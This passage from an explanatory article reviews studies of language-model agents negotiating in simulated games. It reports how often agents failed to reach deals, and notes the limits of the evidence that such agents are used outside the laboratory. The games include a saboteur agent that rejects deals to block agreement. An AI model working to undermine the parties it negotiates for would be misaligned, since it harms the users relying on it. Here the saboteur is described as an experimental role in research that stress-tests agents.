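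Under the existing rule, an agent that recognises the saboteur should realise that its own rejection will block the deal, but the models rarely did. In about 90% of the games that Gemini's agents failed to settle when they had trust ratings, an honest agent had proposed a deal that every honest party could accept, but the saboteur and a single hard bargainer had rejected it. According to the researchers' analysis of the agents' private reasoning, the hard bargainer noticed in only 0.8% of cases that its vote was decisive.

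A model's failure to find a good trade is harder to fix by changing the message rules. When Llama 3.1 8B settled near an even split, both agents had followed the protocol, and the deal was better for both than no deal. A mediator could have found a better trade if both agents had reported their scores honestly.

### Agents outside the laboratory

None of these experiments involved a real purchase. The later version of AgenticPay comes closest because it takes its products from real data, such as Airbnb listings and New York taxi trips, but language models play all the buyers and sellers.

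Albayaydh and Zhao report that more than 150 organisations have adopted A2A and give PayPal's agents for merchants as an example. They don't say what those agents negotiate or how the deals turn out. A company that has adopted A2A doesn't necessarily let its agents bargain, because the standard covers any work one agent hands to another. Sarker and colleagues cite a 2022 article about Walmart's automated negotiations with suppliers, but their own evidence comes entirely from simulated games.

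A useful field study of linked items would count how often an agent bought a flight but then failed to get a room, and how much the user lost. An overall deal rate would not show these failures, because the flight would count as a success.
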